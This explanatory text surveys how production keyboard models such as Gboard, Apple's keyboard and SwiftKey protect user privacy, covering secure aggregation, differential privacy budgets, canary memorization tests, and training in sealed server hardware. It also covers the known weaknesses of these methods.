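A real update has millions of numbers, so two phones agree on a short secret from which each generates the full list of masks. With 1,024 phones and about a million parameters, each phone sends 1.73 times as much data as it would without the protocol. According to *Federated Learning with Autotuned Communication-Efficient Secure Aggregation* (2019), the protocol still works if a third of the phones drop out, and stays secure even if an attacker controls a third of the phones and sees everything on the server.

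### What secure aggregation leaves exposed

The sum itself can reveal a person's data. If Ben and Ana share their values, 8 and −6, they can subtract them from the total of 12 to get Marta's 10. In a larger group, the server can still see that at least one person typed a certain word, and outside knowledge may reveal who it was. The new model could also memorize an unusual sentence from the sum, so keyboard developers add noise as well.

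Recovering whole texts from a large sum is much harder. With 500 phones and 1,600 words on each, a round covers about 800,000 words, far more than the attacks on transformers in the table had to separate. But methods for separating mixed texts are improving. *SOMP* (2026) reports that its gains over earlier attacks are largest for long texts and larger batches.

A dishonest server poses a greater danger, because it chooses the participants. It could group Marta's phone with phones it has invented, then subtract their known values from the sum to find hers. Phones also can't contact each other directly, so the server passes on the keys they use to agree on masks and could substitute its own. Google checks that participating phones are genuine, which protects the server from fake phones but doesn't stop the server from faking the rest of Marta's group. Suliman and Leith cite another attack,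 in which the server sends different models to different phones. If every phone except Marta's receives a model that produces an empty update, the sum equals her update.

Secure aggregation protects users against an intruder or employee who can read the server's memory but can't change its program, even when one company runs both the server and the system that verifies the keys. Suliman and Leith go too far in concluding that it has no security benefit in that case. The protocol's inventors point out that someone who breaks in after the key exchange gains nothing, even with a full record of the messages. Users have to trust the operator only during the brief key exchange, not throughout the training, and the inventors accept this because the code for exchanging keys is small enough for outsiders to inspect.

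Secure aggregation also slows training. The phones and the server exchange messages four times, and the server's computation grows with the square of the number of phones. In 2019 this limited a group to a few hundred phones. Google therefore divided larger rounds into groups and added up the group totals without the protocol, so Marta's update was hidden only among the updates from her group. Apple cited the same overhead when explaining how its system differs from Google's. *LightSecAgg* (2021) identifies rebuilding the masks of phones that drop out as a major bottleneck. *Secure Single-Server Vector Aggregation with (Poly)Logarithmic Overhead* presents protocols in which each phone's work grows much more slowly with the size of the group.

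This overhead helps explain why Google was slow to use the protocol for Gboard. Bonawitz and colleagues included it as an option in their 2019 system, but Suliman and Leith knew of no real-world deployment three years later. Zhang and colleagues report that in June 2023 Google launched the first Gboard language model to combine secure aggregation with differential privacy. In *Advances in private training for production on-device language models*, Xu and Zhang (2024) count more than 30 Gboard language models, of which only those for US English and Spanish in Spain used secure aggregation. Users of the other models depended on Google's access rules to keep anyone from examining their updates.

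### The limits of a phone

Training must not drain the battery, use up mobile data or slow down the phone, so Google's system runs only when a phone is idle, charging and on wifi or another unmetered network. It stops as soon as any of these conditions ends. In a mostly American population, four times as many phones took part at the busiest hour as at the quietest. Training Gboard's next-word model took about seven times as long as it would have in a data centre.

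These conditions also affect whose language the model learns. Bonawitz and colleagues note that most people in some countries rarely have an unmetered connection, and their system excluded phones with less than two gigabytes of memory. They had not seen these gaps in participation make a model worse in live tests, but a test that averages over all users could miss poorer suggestions for people whose phones seldom take part.

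Engineers can't see the training text, so they test their ideas on substitutes such as Wikipedia, which differs greatly from text messages. Their programs must also run on phones whose software may be many months out of date.

Model size is the hardest limit to overcome. *Federated Learning of Gboard Language Models with Differential Privacy* (2023) still used the network design from 2018, and the largest Gboard models that Zhang and colleagues mention had about three million parameters. Gemma 3 4B is more than a thousand times larger. At two bytes per parameter, it takes up eight gigabytes, and ordinary training needs about eight more for the gradient. Uploading a full update at one megabyte per second, the upper end of what McMahan and colleagues expected in 2016, would take more than two hours. Secure aggregation would nearly double that time.

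LoRA makes the upload much smaller, but the phone still has to store the whole model and run it during training. Xu and Zhang see sealed server hardware as a way to train substantially larger models, but users' text would then have to leave the phone.

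## Differential privacy in production keyboard models

Secure aggregation doesn't stop a keyboard model from memorizing what users type, so developers also add random noise. In Apple's system for counting words and emoji, the phone adds the noise before it sends anything. Google's server usually adds it after combining the phones' updates.

### Noise added on the phone

In local differential privacy, each phone randomizes its own data, like the people flipping coins in the drug survey, so the company never receives an exact answer. Apple's *Learning with Privacy at Scale* describes using this method to count emoji and discover new words among users who have opted in.

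Suppose Marta types a cake emoji. Her phone turns it into a row of 1,024 bits, all of them 0 except for a single 1. The position of the 1 depends on the emoji and on a formula that the phone picks at random from 65,536 candidates. The phone then flips each bit with probability:

1 / (e^(ε/2) + 1)

Apple uses an epsilon of 4 for emoji, so each bit in the row a phone sends has about a 12% chance of being flipped. The 1 that encodes the emoji survives 88% of the time, but about 120 zeros also become ones, so the server can't identify the original 1. The server adds up the rows from many phones and corrects for the expected number of flips to estimate how often people used each emoji.

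New words are harder to find because the server has no list of candidates to check. There are 52^10 possible ten-letter strings of upper- and lower-case letters, far too many to try. Apple's phones send a randomized version of the word along with a randomized fragment of it, tagged with a number computed from the whole word. The server joins common fragments with matching tags and checks whether the resulting word is common too. Apple found abbreviations such as "wyd", the song title "Despacito", and many words without their last letter, such as "lov" and "kno". The letters were missing because users reaching for "e" or "w" had accidentally hit the suggestion bar above the keys.

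Local noise makes the counts much less accurate. With a million emoji records, the random flips alone cause a typical error of about 425 in each count. A trusted server that counted exactly and added noise once could offer the same epsilon with a typical error below one. An error of 425 hardly matters for a popular emoji, but it can hide a rare word. The problem is far worse for a model update, because the phone has to hide millions of numbers at once.

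Apple later used a similar method for Genmoji, custom emoji that a model generates from a user's description. Phones report whether a certain fragment of text has appeared on them, but sometimes send a random response instead. Apple sets how often they do this so that it can discover a term only if hundreds of people use it.

### Apple's daily budget

Apple at first gave few details about its privacy budget, so Tang, Korolova and colleagues worked it out by decompiling the code and watching it run (*Privacy Loss in Apple's Implementation of Differential Privacy on MacOS 10.12*, 2017). Each item a computer sent had an epsilon of 1 or 2, but the system allowed a total of up to 16 a day across four uses. This allowance was renewed daily with no lifetime limit, so the total could reach 480 after 30 days, which is too high for a meaningful guarantee.

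These totals assume that someone can link all the records from one device. Apple sends the records without device identifiers, discards IP addresses on arrival and shuffles the records, so they are hard to link. In *A list of real-world uses of differential privacy*, Ted puts Apple's daily budgets at 4 for emoji and 16 for new words, and expects that accounting for the shuffling would give a tighter guarantee. But the shuffling happens on Apple's server, so users who rely on it have to trust Apple, and local differential privacy is supposed to make that trust unnecessary.

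Google's search for new Gboard words shows how much epsilon can depend on that trust. According to Ted, epsilon is 10 for someone who sees what a single phone sends, but 0.32 for someone who sees only the combined result. Both values are for the protection of a single word, and a user can contribute up to 60 words in 60 days.

### Noise added on the server

In central differential privacy, users trust the server to add the noise, which then protects them from anyone who sees the finished model. For federated learning, the calculation is:

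Clipped update = update × min(1, C / length of the update)

Change to the model = (sum of clipped updates + noise) / number of phones

Each phone clips its update to a maximum length of C, the clipping limit, before sending it. The length of an update is the square root of the sum of its squared numbers. The noise has a standard deviation of z × C, where z is the noise multiplier.

For British English, Google used a clipping limit of 5, a noise multiplier of 7 and at least 6,500 phones per round. The noise therefore has a standard deviation of 35 (5 × 7) in every direction the model could change. If only Marta's phone pushes the model towards an unusual phrase, its push is at most 5, well below the noise's standard deviation. If 650 phones push in the same direction, their total can reach 3,250. The model can therefore learn common phrases while retaining very little from any one phone.

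This protection reduces accuracy less when cohorts are larger. *Federated Learning of Gboard Language Models with Differential Privacy* compares training with 500 phones and a noise multiplier of 0.54 to training with 6,500 phones and a multiplier of 7. Both numbers are 13 times as large in the second case, so the average update contains about the same amount of noise. The final models were about equally accurate, but the second had a much stronger privacy guarantee. Training it required 13 times as many phones to do the computation.

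### The 2020 model and its canaries

The usual way of calculating epsilon assumes that the server secretly picks participants at random. If it chose 20,000 of four million phones in each round, each phone would have a 0.5% chance of taking part. An observer couldn't know whether a particular phone had taken part, so the server could add less noise for the same epsilon.

In practice, phones aren't selected purely at random. Each phone's charging and network connection determine when it can take part, and Google gives lower priority to phones that took part recently. Google also doesn't know exactly how many phones could take part. *Federated Learning with Formal Differential Privacy Guarantees* (McMahan and Thakurta, 2022) describes an extreme case in which a round needs 1,000 phones and only 1,000 are available. All of them have to take part, so the selection isn't random and adds no privacy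 protection.

Despite this problem, Google trained a Spanish next-word model with clipping and noise, as Ramaswamy, Thakkar and colleagues report in *Training Production Language Models without Memorizing User Data* (2020). Each of the 2,000 training rounds used 20,000 phones, with a noise multiplier of about 0.8. In live use, the model's first suggestion was right 11.03% of the time, compared with 10.24% for the older n-gram model. With perfectly random sampling, epsilon would have been 5.36 for a population of four million phones, or 9.86 for two million. The researchers claimed no epsilon because they couldn't verify the sampling or the population size.

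The researchers tested the model with canaries, each made of five random Spanish words. They placed each canary on one, four or 16 simulated phones. Each simulated phone held 200 sentences, of which one, 14 or all 200 were copies of the canary. These phones were always available and took part in training about 1,150 times each, 10 to 100 times as often as a real phone.

After training, the researchers gave the model the first two words of each canary and searched for the five most likely endings. They also ranked the true ending against two million random ones. These are the main results:

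| Phones with the canary | Copies on each phone | Canaries recovered | Rank among two million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 200 | 0 of 3 | 270,000 to 894,000 |
| 4 | 14 | 1 of 3 | 1 to 762 |
| 4 | 200 | 0 of 3 | 263 to 4,900 |
| 16 | 1 | 0 of 3 | 3,700 to 129,000 |
| 16 | 14 | 3 of 3 | 1 |
| 16 | 200 | 3 of 3 | 1 |

The single-phone canaries in the first row appeared about 230,000 times in training, but the model did not memorize them. The three canaries with 14 copies on each of four phones appeared only 64,400 times, yet the researchers recovered one of them. The number of phones therefore mattered more than the number of copies, as expected, because clipping limits a phone's influence however often a phrase appears on it.

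Differential privacy protects a group much less than it protects one user. Ramaswamy and colleagues calculate that an epsilon of 1 and a delta of 10^-8 for one person become an epsilon of 16 and a delta of 0.53 for 16 people. Weaker group protection is often desirable because a keyboard should learn phrases that many people use, but it is less desirable when the phrase is a private address that a whole family types.

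The researchers did only one training run, with three canaries per setting, because another would have taken three more weeks. They also acknowledge that a cleverer attack, such as one that examines the model's parameters, might reveal more.

### Noise that cancels

*Practical and Private (Deep) Learning Without Sampling or Shuffling* (Kairouz, McMahan and colleagues, 2021) introduced a way to calculate a privacy guarantee without random sampling. The Google researchers called their method DP-FTRL, after an older technique named "follow the regularized leader". In this method, the model after 100 rounds depends on the sum of all 100 updates. Only these running sums need to be accurate, so the server can add noise in one round and subtract some of it later.

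The server groups rounds into blocks and draws separate noise for each round, each pair of rounds, each group of four, and so on. To get the sum of the first seven rounds, it adds the block for rounds 1 to 4, the block for rounds 5 and 6, and round 7. The result contains three draws of noise instead of seven.

The reduction in noise grows with the length of training. Over 2,000 rounds, a running sum combines at most ten blocks. Each block needs more noise than a single ordinary round, because a phone's update can be part of up to 11 blocks. But if each phone takes part only once, the noise in the sum is at most about ten times that of a single ordinary round. With independent noise in every round, the sum's noise would reach about 45 times that of a single round by the end, for the same privacy.

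This guarantee holds whichever phones are available, as long as each one waits long enough before taking part again. Google enforces a minimum gap with a timer on each phone. With a longer gap, a phone takes part less often and its updates share fewer blocks.

Repeated participation is easy to account for incorrectly. In the first published version, Kairouz and colleagues overlooked that one user could contribute several times to the same block. They later corrected the proof and their results on three image datasets. Their method was more accurate than ordinary training with random sampling at moderate to large epsilons, but needed more computation to match it at small ones. However, proper random sampling isn't available on phones.

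In February 2022, Google announced a Spanish next-word model trained with DP-FTRL. It had 1.3 million parameters and trained for 2,000 rounds over six days, with 6,500 phones per round. A phone could take part at most once every 24 hours. The privacy guarantee was a rho of 0.81, or an epsilon of 8.9 at a delta of 10^-10. As far as McMahan and Thakurta knew, no one had previously announced a formal privacy guarantee for a production neural network trained directly on user data. The model was better than the 2020 version.

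Google describes Gboard's guarantee, a rho of 0.81, as stronger than the rho of 2.63 that the US Census Bureau chose for its 2020 census, but the comparison doesn't establish that Gboard users had better protection. As Ted notes, the Census figure covers replacing one person's record with another, while Google's covers removing a phone's data. Under the replacement rule, Google's figure could rise to 3.24.

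### Results for more than twenty models

By 2023, Google had trained more than 20 Gboard models with DP-FTRL, all with a noise multiplier of 7. Most of the models used 6,500 phones per round. The models' rho values, where lower means stronger privacy, ranged from about 0.2 to 2. The team first trained each model on public web text, which reduced training on users' phones by about 1,000 rounds. The team also lengthened the timers that limit how often each phone can participate, to as much as six days.

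*Federated Learning of Gboard Language Models with Differential Privacy* compares the new next-word models with the ones they replaced, in live use:

| Market | Previous model | Change in accuracy | Rho |
|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | N-gram | +12.5% | 0.48 |
| Italy | N-gram | +9.9% | 0.71 |
| France | N-gram | +8.5% | 0.89 |
| Portugal | N-gram | +7.8% | 1.86 |
| United Kingdom | N-gram | +7.7% | 0.48 |
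| Spain | Neural, with DP | +0.5% | 0.35 |
| United States | Neural, without DP | +0.1% | 1.31 |

In the five markets with an n-gram model, users gained from the switch to a neural network, so the results don't show how much the added privacy hurt performance. The American comparison is more informative. The new model was about as accurate as the non-private one, but users picked its suggestions 0.4% less often. Pre-training on public text contributed to this result and may have hidden some of the harm from the noise.

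Google then trained another American model with secure aggregation, a longer timer and half as many rounds. Its rho was 0.25, down from 1.31, and its accuracy was almost the same.

A second group of models ranks possible words while the user is still typing. In seven markets, users changed 0.7% to 2.0% fewer words and typed 0.3% to 0.8% faster. These gains are small for each person but apply to everything they type.

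Google now requires differential privacy for every new Gboard language model it trains on user data. According to Xu and Zhang, all of Gboard's neural next-word models met this requirement by February 2024.

### Weaker protection for smaller languages

A phone can't wait longer for its next turn than it takes to go through all the other phones, which limits the gap that a developer can enforce:

largest possible gap = population / cohort

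Spain had an estimated 4.21 million eligible phones. With 6,500 in each round, the largest possible gap is about 647 rounds. Portugal had an estimated 0.83 million eligible phones, which allows a gap of only about 128 rounds.

| Market | Estimated phones | Largest possible gap | Gap achieved | Rounds of training | Rho |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Portugal | 0.83 million | 128 | 54 | 530 | 1.86 |
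| Spain | 4.21 million | 647 | 526 | 1,900 | 0.35 |
| India (English) | 7.72 million | 1,188 | 170 | 1,290 | 1.14 |
| United States | 13 million | 2,000 | 371 | 2,800 | 1.31 |
| Brazil | 16.6 million | 2,554 | 909 | 3,600 | 0.45 |

Although the Portuguese model trained for far fewer rounds than the Spanish one, its rho was more than five times as high. That rho corresponds to an epsilon of 13.69, above the limit of 10 that Ponomareva and colleagues consider reasonable. Even with the largest possible gap between turns, a phone training the Portuguese model could have taken part five times in 530 rounds.

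India and the United States had more phones than Spain but weaker guarantees, because their gaps fell far short of the maximum. Engineers set the timer in hours, but the privacy guarantee depends on the gap in rounds, and they can't predict exactly how fast the rounds will go. Google could improve the American guarantee much more than the Portuguese one by changing the settings.

A developer with a small population of phones can use smaller cohorts to allow longer gaps between each phone's contributions, but the same noise is then spread over fewer phones and harms the model more. Increasing the noise also harms the model. Pooling several countries works better if their users write alike. Google trained one Spanish model on phones from several Latin American countries, reached an epsilon of 0.994, and launched the model in Colombia, Ecuador, Guatemala, Mexico and Venezuela. Portugal could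 be pooled with Brazil, but Brazil has 20 times as many phones, so Brazilian usage would probably dominate the suggestions.

### Improvements to the noise

DP-FTRL originally used the same tree of blocks for every training run. A newer method, matrix factorization, searches before training for the best way to reuse and cancel noise, given the planned number of rounds and the gap. This change alone reduced rho from 0.52 to 0.24 in one production model. In the Spanish model for Spain, it lowered epsilon from 5.37 to 3.42.

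The method can give strong protection when the population is large. For Brazilian Portuguese, Google used more than 12,000 phones in each of 2,000 rounds and let each phone take part at most twice. The resulting epsilon was 0.994, so seeing the model could increase an observer's odds that a given phone took part by a factor of at most 2.7. The 2023 model for Portugal, a smaller country, had a far weaker guarantee: its epsilon was 13.69, which puts the corresponding limit at about 880,000.

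Matrix factorization is harder to use than the tree. It loses much of its advantage if training takes longer or the gap is smaller than planned. The server also has to store hundreds or thousands of old sets of noise, each as large as the model. At four bytes per number, 500 sets for a model with 6.4 million parameters take up about 13 gigabytes.

McMahan, Xu and Zhang (2024), in *A Hassle-free Algorithm for Private Learning in Practice*, propose keeping about four running summaries of the earlier noise instead. In each round, the server subtracts part of these summaries from the new noise and gradually reduces the weight of older contributions. For the same model, this takes about 100 megabytes. The method comes close to matrix factorization in privacy and accuracy, and it still works if the length of training is misjudged. It was clearly better than the tree in tests on four production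 tasks.

### SwiftKey's central data

Microsoft uses differential privacy in its SwiftKey keyboard, but the text leaves users' phones. *Privacy-Preserving Transformers* (Abouelenin, Abdelrehim and colleagues, 2025) describes training on 628 million sentences from 6.8 million users. Microsoft collects the typing data, replaces names and other entities with a placeholder, and trains the model on its own computers. The stored text could therefore leak, a risk that Gboard largely avoids.

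Because of privacy regulations, Microsoft had previously trained SwiftKey models only on text from 2018 or earlier. Differential privacy let it use newer, more useful text. Microsoft first trained the new model, a small transformer of about six megabytes, on web pages and Twitter posts. The target epsilon was 14, at a delta of 10^-8.

The researchers also trained versions without noise, which gives a direct measure of the cost:

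| Training data | Next word correct, without DP | Next word correct, with DP |
|---|---|---|
| 280 million sentences, 1.9 million users | 17.05% | 16.31% |
| 628 million sentences, 6.8 million users | 17.27% | 17.17% |

With more users, the loss shrank from 0.74 to 0.10 percentage points. This fits Gboard's experience that a large population makes privacy cheaper.

After longer training, the transformer reached 17.34%, compared with 16.20% for the production model, an older type of neural network. Most of that gain probably came from the transformer's larger vocabulary of 20,000 words, since a network of the older type with the same vocabulary reached 17.32%. The two models performed almost the same in the live test. The newest users corrected slightly less of their typing with the transformer, but it made little difference for everyone else because SwiftKey's personal dictionary had already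 learned their habits.

The guarantee may also protect some users less than the stated epsilon suggests. Some people contributed 20 sentences and others about 67,000. To keep heavy users from dominating, Abouelenin and colleagues drew sentences at random and allowed each user at most one per batch. With batches of about 65,000 sentences, someone who contributed 67,000 would appear in almost every batch, while someone who contributed 20 would appear in about one in 480. A correct user-level epsilon has to hold for the heavy user, and the researchers don't explain how they accounted for this.

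### What the published budgets leave out

Gboard's guarantee covers a single device, so someone who types on both a phone and a tablet has less protection. If both devices took part in training as much as allowed, that person's privacy-loss bound, rho, could be four times the published value. When several people share a device, the guarantee covers all of them together.

The privacy guarantee also covers only one training run. Gboard uses separate models to suggest the next word and to rank words during typing, and it replaces them over time. A phone in Spain could have contributed to the 2022 next-word model (rho 0.81), its successor (0.35) and the 2023 ranking model (0.89). Together these give a rho of 2.05, which corresponds to an epsilon of roughly 14. Tang and colleagues found the same problem at Apple, although Google renews its privacy budget with each model instead of every day.

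When Google calculates privacy loss, it doesn't count the training runs it uses to choose settings or the live tests that help it pick the final version. In 2020, Ramaswamy's team avoided privacy loss from choosing settings by using public posts from Stack Overflow, a site for programmers. The 2023 team chose settings with small runs on users' phones, but found that the same settings worked for many languages, which may make most such runs unnecessary.

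Even with secure aggregation, users have to trust Google's server to add the noise correctly. Zhang and colleagues describe an alternative in which every phone adds a little noise before secure aggregation, so that some protection remains even if the server is malicious. Strong guarantees are harder to reach this way. Google used this method to train a text-selection feature for Android, with a reported epsilon "in the hundreds". Google's newest system adds the noise inside sealed server hardware. *Toward provably private learning from federated data* (2026) reports a rho of 0.215 for this system, compared with 0.641 for the previous English model.

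### The dispute over large epsilons

Many of the guarantees are weak by the standards of the theory. Four of the seven ranking models from 2023 had an epsilon of 9.01, which barely limits what an observer can infer in the worst case. Tang and colleagues stress that the risk grows exponentially with epsilon, so a guarantee with a large epsilon is much weaker than one with a small epsilon.

Google's researchers reply that differential privacy is useful even when epsilon is large. Kairouz and colleagues consider it much better in practice than training without differential privacy. McMahan and Thakurta make the same argument even for a very large rho. They reason that the method forces a developer to limit each user's influence, and that better algorithms or more data can strengthen the guarantee later. Xu and Zhang add that tests with real attacks suggest the models leak less than the worst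 case allows.

The canary results from 2020 support this reply. The model had no certified epsilon, yet it didn't memorize phrases from a single phone, even with far more exposure to them than a real user would cause. But canary tests can't rule out stronger attacks. A large epsilon is therefore reasonable as an additional safeguard, but it can't justify telling users that their data is anonymous.

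Keyboard models are also unusually easy to protect. The Gboard models from 2023 had 2.4 to 6.4 million parameters and fixed vocabularies of 10,000 to 30,000 words, which exclude details such as Marta's patient number. A large assistant can spell out any number and memorize far more text, so a real attacker could extract more from it at the same epsilon.

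## Training on uploaded data inside sealed server hardware

In Gboard's older system, the model has to be small enough to train on a phone, and users have to trust Google's server to add the promised noise. Google's newest system addresses both problems by moving the training to servers with hardware designed to keep even Google from seeing the data. This requires phones to upload what people type.

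### Sealed hardware and remote attestation

On an ordinary server, an administrator can read anything a program holds in memory. A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a part of the server that the processor seals off from the administrator. Google's system uses TEE technology from AMD and Intel. AMD's version, SEV-SNP, protects a whole virtual machine, a simulated computer running on a real one. As *SNPGuard* (2024) explains, a small security processor on the chip creates a separate encryption key for each protected machine. The chip encrypts the machine's data before writing it to memory and stops the administrator's software from changing that memory.

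Encryption wouldn't protect Marta if the sealed program passed on her text, so her phone also needs to verify which program is running, using a process called remote attestation. The hardware computes a fingerprint of the software, a short value that changes if anyone alters the software. The chip signs a report containing the fingerprint, using a key derived from secrets built into it. Marta's phone can check that the signature comes from a genuine chip and that the fingerprint belongs to a program it accepts. Because the source code is public, anyone can rebuild the program and confirm that it has the same fingerprint.

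The fingerprint also has to cover everything that runs before the program. *Confidential Federated Computations* (Eichner, Ramage and colleagues, 2024) describes the design behind Google's system, which starts with firmware short enough for one expert to review completely. Each layer of software then measures the next.

### One upload through Google's system

*Toward provably private learning from federated data* describes how Google now trains Gboard models. When Marta's phone is charging on wifi, Google's server sends it an encryption key and an access policy. The policy contains the complete training program and the fingerprints of the software that may run it. The matching decryption key stays in a key management service, which itself runs in TEEs.

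Before uploading anything, the phone checks that Rekor, a public log run by an independent non-profit, lists both the policy and the key service's software. Outsiders would notice if anyone removed or changed an entry, so Google can't secretly give Marta's phone a policy that allows more than everyone else's.

The phone then encrypts the training text, ties it to the policy and uploads it. Once enough phones have done this, Google starts the training program in a TEE. The key service checks the TEE's attestation report and releases the decryption keys only if the software matches the policy. The program can share the work with other TEEs after checking their reports. It applies clipping and noise as in the older system, and only the noised results leave the sealed hardware. The program can also enforce a limit on the privacy budget. An example in the paper stops with an error if rho exceeds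 0.58.

An operator could fake a crash to repeat a round with fresh noise, then average the results to remove some of the noise. The key service prevents this by recording what the program has already released. For example, if the program releases a model every ten rounds and crashes in round 206, it can resume from a state saved after any of rounds 200 to 205, but not from an earlier one.

The decryption keys expire after a set time, such as 30 days, which makes the uploaded text unreadable. Outsiders can't verify that this happens on time. As Eichner and colleagues point out, a program inside a TEE has no easy way to get the time from a trusted source.

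### Whether this is still federated learning

The text Marta typed now leaves her phone, although in encrypted form.

Google still calls this federated learning, using a definition it introduced in 2024. Under that definition, a complete system should let participating devices control their data, which programs may use it, and how those programs anonymize the results, wherever the training takes place. One argument for this definition is that keeping text on the phone never fully protected it, since Suliman and Leith recovered most of the words from updates to Gboard's model. Phone owners also couldn't check what Google's server did with those updates. Before uploading text, the phone can now check which programs will be able to read it.

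But McMahan and colleagues coined the term for training that leaves the data on users' devices, and many people still understand it that way. Under the new definition, software that Google wrote exercises the "control", and Marta can still only opt out. A failure would also expose more, because someone who defeats the sealed hardware can read the training text directly instead of having to reconstruct her words from an update.

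The broader definition is reasonable in a technical paper that explains it, but a notice to users that used the term "federated learning" would be misleading unless it also said that their phones upload the text.

### Results for Gboard

The clearest improvement is that more people's phones contribute. During 38 days of training a Japanese model with the older system, 35.5 million phones were available at some point, but only 8.5 million contributed. Another 20.5 million never received a task, and 6.5 million received at least one but never finished any. Phones that were often available, or available at unpopular times, were more likely to take part, so their owners had more influence on the model.

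With the new system, Google collected 17.8 million uploads in about six days and used all of them. Preparing an upload takes much less work than training, so phones rarely failed to finish. But they still had to be charging and on wifi, so the change does little for people who seldom have wifi.

Collecting the text first also makes it possible to space out each phone's contributions as far as the number of uploads allows. For an English model trained for 5,000 rounds, a phone could contribute up to eight times in the older system, but only three times in the new one. The same privacy budget therefore required much less noise:

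| | Older system | Sealed hardware |
|---|---|---|
| Japanese model: phones that contributed | 8.5 million | 17.8 million |
| English model: smallest gap between a phone's turns | 561 rounds | 1,822 rounds |
| English model: noise multiplier needed for a rho of 0.232 | 9.54 | 5.16 |
| English model in live test: rho | 0.641 | 0.215 |
| English model in live test: training time | 2 months | 3 weeks |

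Each group in the live test had 3.5 million phones. People typed about as fast and changed about as many words with the new model as with the one it was meant to replace. Google had therefore used the improvement to strengthen privacy rather than to make the suggestions more accurate.

With the simple conversion formula and a delta of 10^-10, the two rho values correspond to epsilons of about 8.3 and 4.7. Consider an observer who thinks there is a 1% chance that Marta's phone contributed. Ignoring delta, seeing the older model could raise that probability to at most 98%, and seeing the new one to at most 52%. This is a substantial improvement in the worst case, but the new epsilon is still well above the value of 1 that Ponomareva and colleagues call strong. The new rho is for the best version Google tested live.

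Further gains may be possible, because Google tried only one configuration per model and its operators can still see which encrypted uploads the program uses in each round. Hiding which uploads are used would allow a stronger privacy guarantee with the same noise.

This method has not yet been shown to work for training a large assistant. The largest model trained this way so far has 10 million parameters, little more than the 6.4 million of an earlier Gboard model and 400 times fewer than Gemma 3 4B. The phone's memory no longer limits model size, but Google expects that much larger models may need graphics processors (GPUs) inside the sealed environment and faster communication between machines.

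### Private statistics on AI use

Developers can also learn from interaction traces without training on them. *Toward provably private analytics and insights into GenAI use* (Cheu, Lagzdin and colleagues, 2025) describes a sister system that uses the same kind of key service and public log but releases statistics instead of a model. Google uses the system for Recorder, an app that transcribes and summarizes speech on Pixel phones.

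*Toward provably private insights into AI use* (Lagzdin and Ramage, 2025) describes a system that analyzes transcripts from people who have switched on a setting called "Improve for everyone". Inside a TEE, Gemma 3 4B assigns each transcript to a topic. The system counts the transcripts in each topic, adds noise to the counts and releases them with an epsilon of 1.

The developers can ask the model almost anything. If someone asked which recordings mention Marta's illness, her data might change the count by one, but the noise added to the count would hide the difference. The system also resets the model after each transcript so that it can't carry information from one person to the next.

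The system limits how many topics one upload can count towards. It chooses this limit automatically from the 83rd percentile of topics per upload, which could reveal private information. Suppose an attacker adds 99 fake uploads to Marta's real one. Of the fakes, 82 have one harmless topic and 17 have both that topic and an embarrassing one. If Marta's upload has only the harmless topic, the 83rd percentile is one topic. If it also has the embarrassing topic, the 83rd percentile is two. Google therefore uses differential privacy to choose the limit as well.

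Lagzdin and Ramage describe the guarantee as user-level, but Cheu and colleagues treat each upload as a separate unit. The two descriptions are equivalent only if a person's phone uploads once for the period in question. Google plans to let the system combine several uploads from one person before it adds noise.

Statistics of this kind can show developers how often users are frustrated or how often a summary is wrong, but developers still have to find examples of better answers elsewhere. The system is also fairly slow. *Towards Provably Private Insights into GenAI Use* (Tandon, 2026) reports that the system runs on ordinary processors and handles up to about 100,000 inputs per batch, and that models of more than 20 billion parameters are still a challenge.

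### Private services that only answer requests

Apple's Private Cloud Compute, Google's Private AI Compute and Meta's Private Processing use sealed or similarly protected servers to run models that are too large for a phone. These services answer users' requests but don't train on them. Each answer goes back to the person who asked, so the services don't need to add noise to it. Marta could have such a service read her hospital letter without giving the company a copy for training, but the company wouldn't learn from her corrections either.

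Google Cloud (2026) announced that Apple's service would also run on its infrastructure, in a collaboration that included Intel and NVIDIA. These services share some weaknesses with the training system. SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) describes research led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden on a common way of connecting to a TEE. An attacker could let a user's device verify a genuine server, then redirect the connection to a compromised machine. The researchers tested seven ways of tying the connection to the proof that the server is genuine, and none prevented the attack. Meta's service was among those affected.

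### Who checks the public log

A public log lists the programs that can read the uploads, but someone still has to judge whether those programs protect privacy. If Google approved and published a policy with a very large epsilon, phones could accept it, and outsiders might not discover the problem until millions of people had uploaded their text.

Eichner and colleagues suggest that phones could also require an independent auditor's signature. Google's production system did not use this option as of March 2025, when they revised their paper. The 2026 paper on Gboard explains how outsiders can inspect the programs but doesn't report that anyone has done so. By contrast, Google's technical brief on Private AI Compute links to a public review by the security company NCC Group.

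Auditors also need policies they can understand. *Federated Learning in Practice* (2024) identifies this as a challenge, because a policy must describe complicated training across many machines yet be simple enough to convince outside researchers. Users also depend on the phone's software to carry out the checks. Google has published the code for these checks, but the apps that contain it may be proprietary, so outsiders may not be able to confirm that an app matches the published code.

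Even without regular audits, the log gives Google a reason not to publish a bad policy. Google can't remove an entry unnoticed, so a researcher could expose the policy years later.

### Leaks from memory access

An operator may be able to learn about data in a TEE without decrypting it, because the operator's software still manages the server's memory and can see which parts a program uses and when. Such indirect clues are called side channels. Chip makers exclude several of them from their security guarantees, so software developers have to deal with them.

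In *SNPeek* (2025), Zhang, Cheu and colleagues, several of whom are Google researchers, tested code that Google had used to find new words for Gboard. They gave it "normal.com" nine times, followed by either the same address or "embarrassing.com". Adding "embarrassing.com" required a new entry in the program's list, so the program ran longer and used memory differently. In a simplified version, an attacker who surrounded one person's input with 99 fake ones could tell every time which of two addresses that person had submitted.

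Differential privacy didn't prevent this, because the noise protected only the published counts. The researchers then added a random number of dummy entries, which hid the person's effect on the final stage of the program. An attacker could still find clues in the earlier stage, where the program collected the inputs. Google's training program does different work, so these results don't show how much it leaks.

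A malicious program can leak far more. In another *SNPeek* experiment, code written to signal users' data through its pattern of memory changes transmitted 497,000 bits per second without errors, enough to copy a page of text in a fraction of a second. In Google's training system, everyone can see the main program, but developers can also load private code that processes one user's data at a time. This code doesn't weaken the formal guarantee for the released model, but it could leak data through side channels.

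Switching to Intel chips would not remove the problem. *TDXRay* (Hornetz, Yavarzadeh and colleagues, 2026) studied similar leaks in Intel's technology and found that most deployments exclude them from their threat model.

### Attacks on the chips

Other attacks break the hardware's protections directly. The Hacker News (2025) reported on TEE.fail, in which researchers attached a device costing less than $1,000 to a server's memory and extracted secret keys from Intel and AMD systems, including some of the keys that sign attestation reports on fully updated machines. AMD said in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) that it planned no fix, because SEV-SNP isn't designed to withstand physical attacks.

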